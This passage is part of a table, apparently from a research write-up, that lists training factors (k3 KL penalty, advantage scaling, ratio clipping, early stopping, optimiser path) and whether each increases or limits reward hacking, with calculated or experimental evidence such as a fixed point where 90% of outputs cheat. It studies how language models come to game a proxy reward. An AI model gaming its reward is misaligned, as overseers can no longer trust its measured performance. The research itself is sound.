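| Prompts and outputs share weights | Can increase it | In a calculation, output d becomes 367 times as likely before training samples it |
| Sampling noise | Unclear | No experiment isolates it |
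| k3 penalty as a loss | Increases it for rare outputs | Exact fixed point: 90% cheats, compared with 2.2% at the optimum |
| Advantage divided by σ | Increases it | Exact fixed point: raises the share of cheats from 90% to 99% when combined with the k3 loss |
| Training never samples a rare exploit | Limits it | Exact calculation with output d |
| Ratio clipping | Delays it | A one-in-a-million token needs at least 76 batches to reach 90%, assuming no overshoot |
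| KL spent on changes the reward ignores | Limits it at a given KL | PPO needed more KL than best-of-n to reach the same decline |
| Path taken by the optimiser | Increases or limits it | Resetting the reference gave higher true reward at a similar proxy reward |
| Stopping early | Limits it | True reward peaked and then fell in PPO and DPO-type training |
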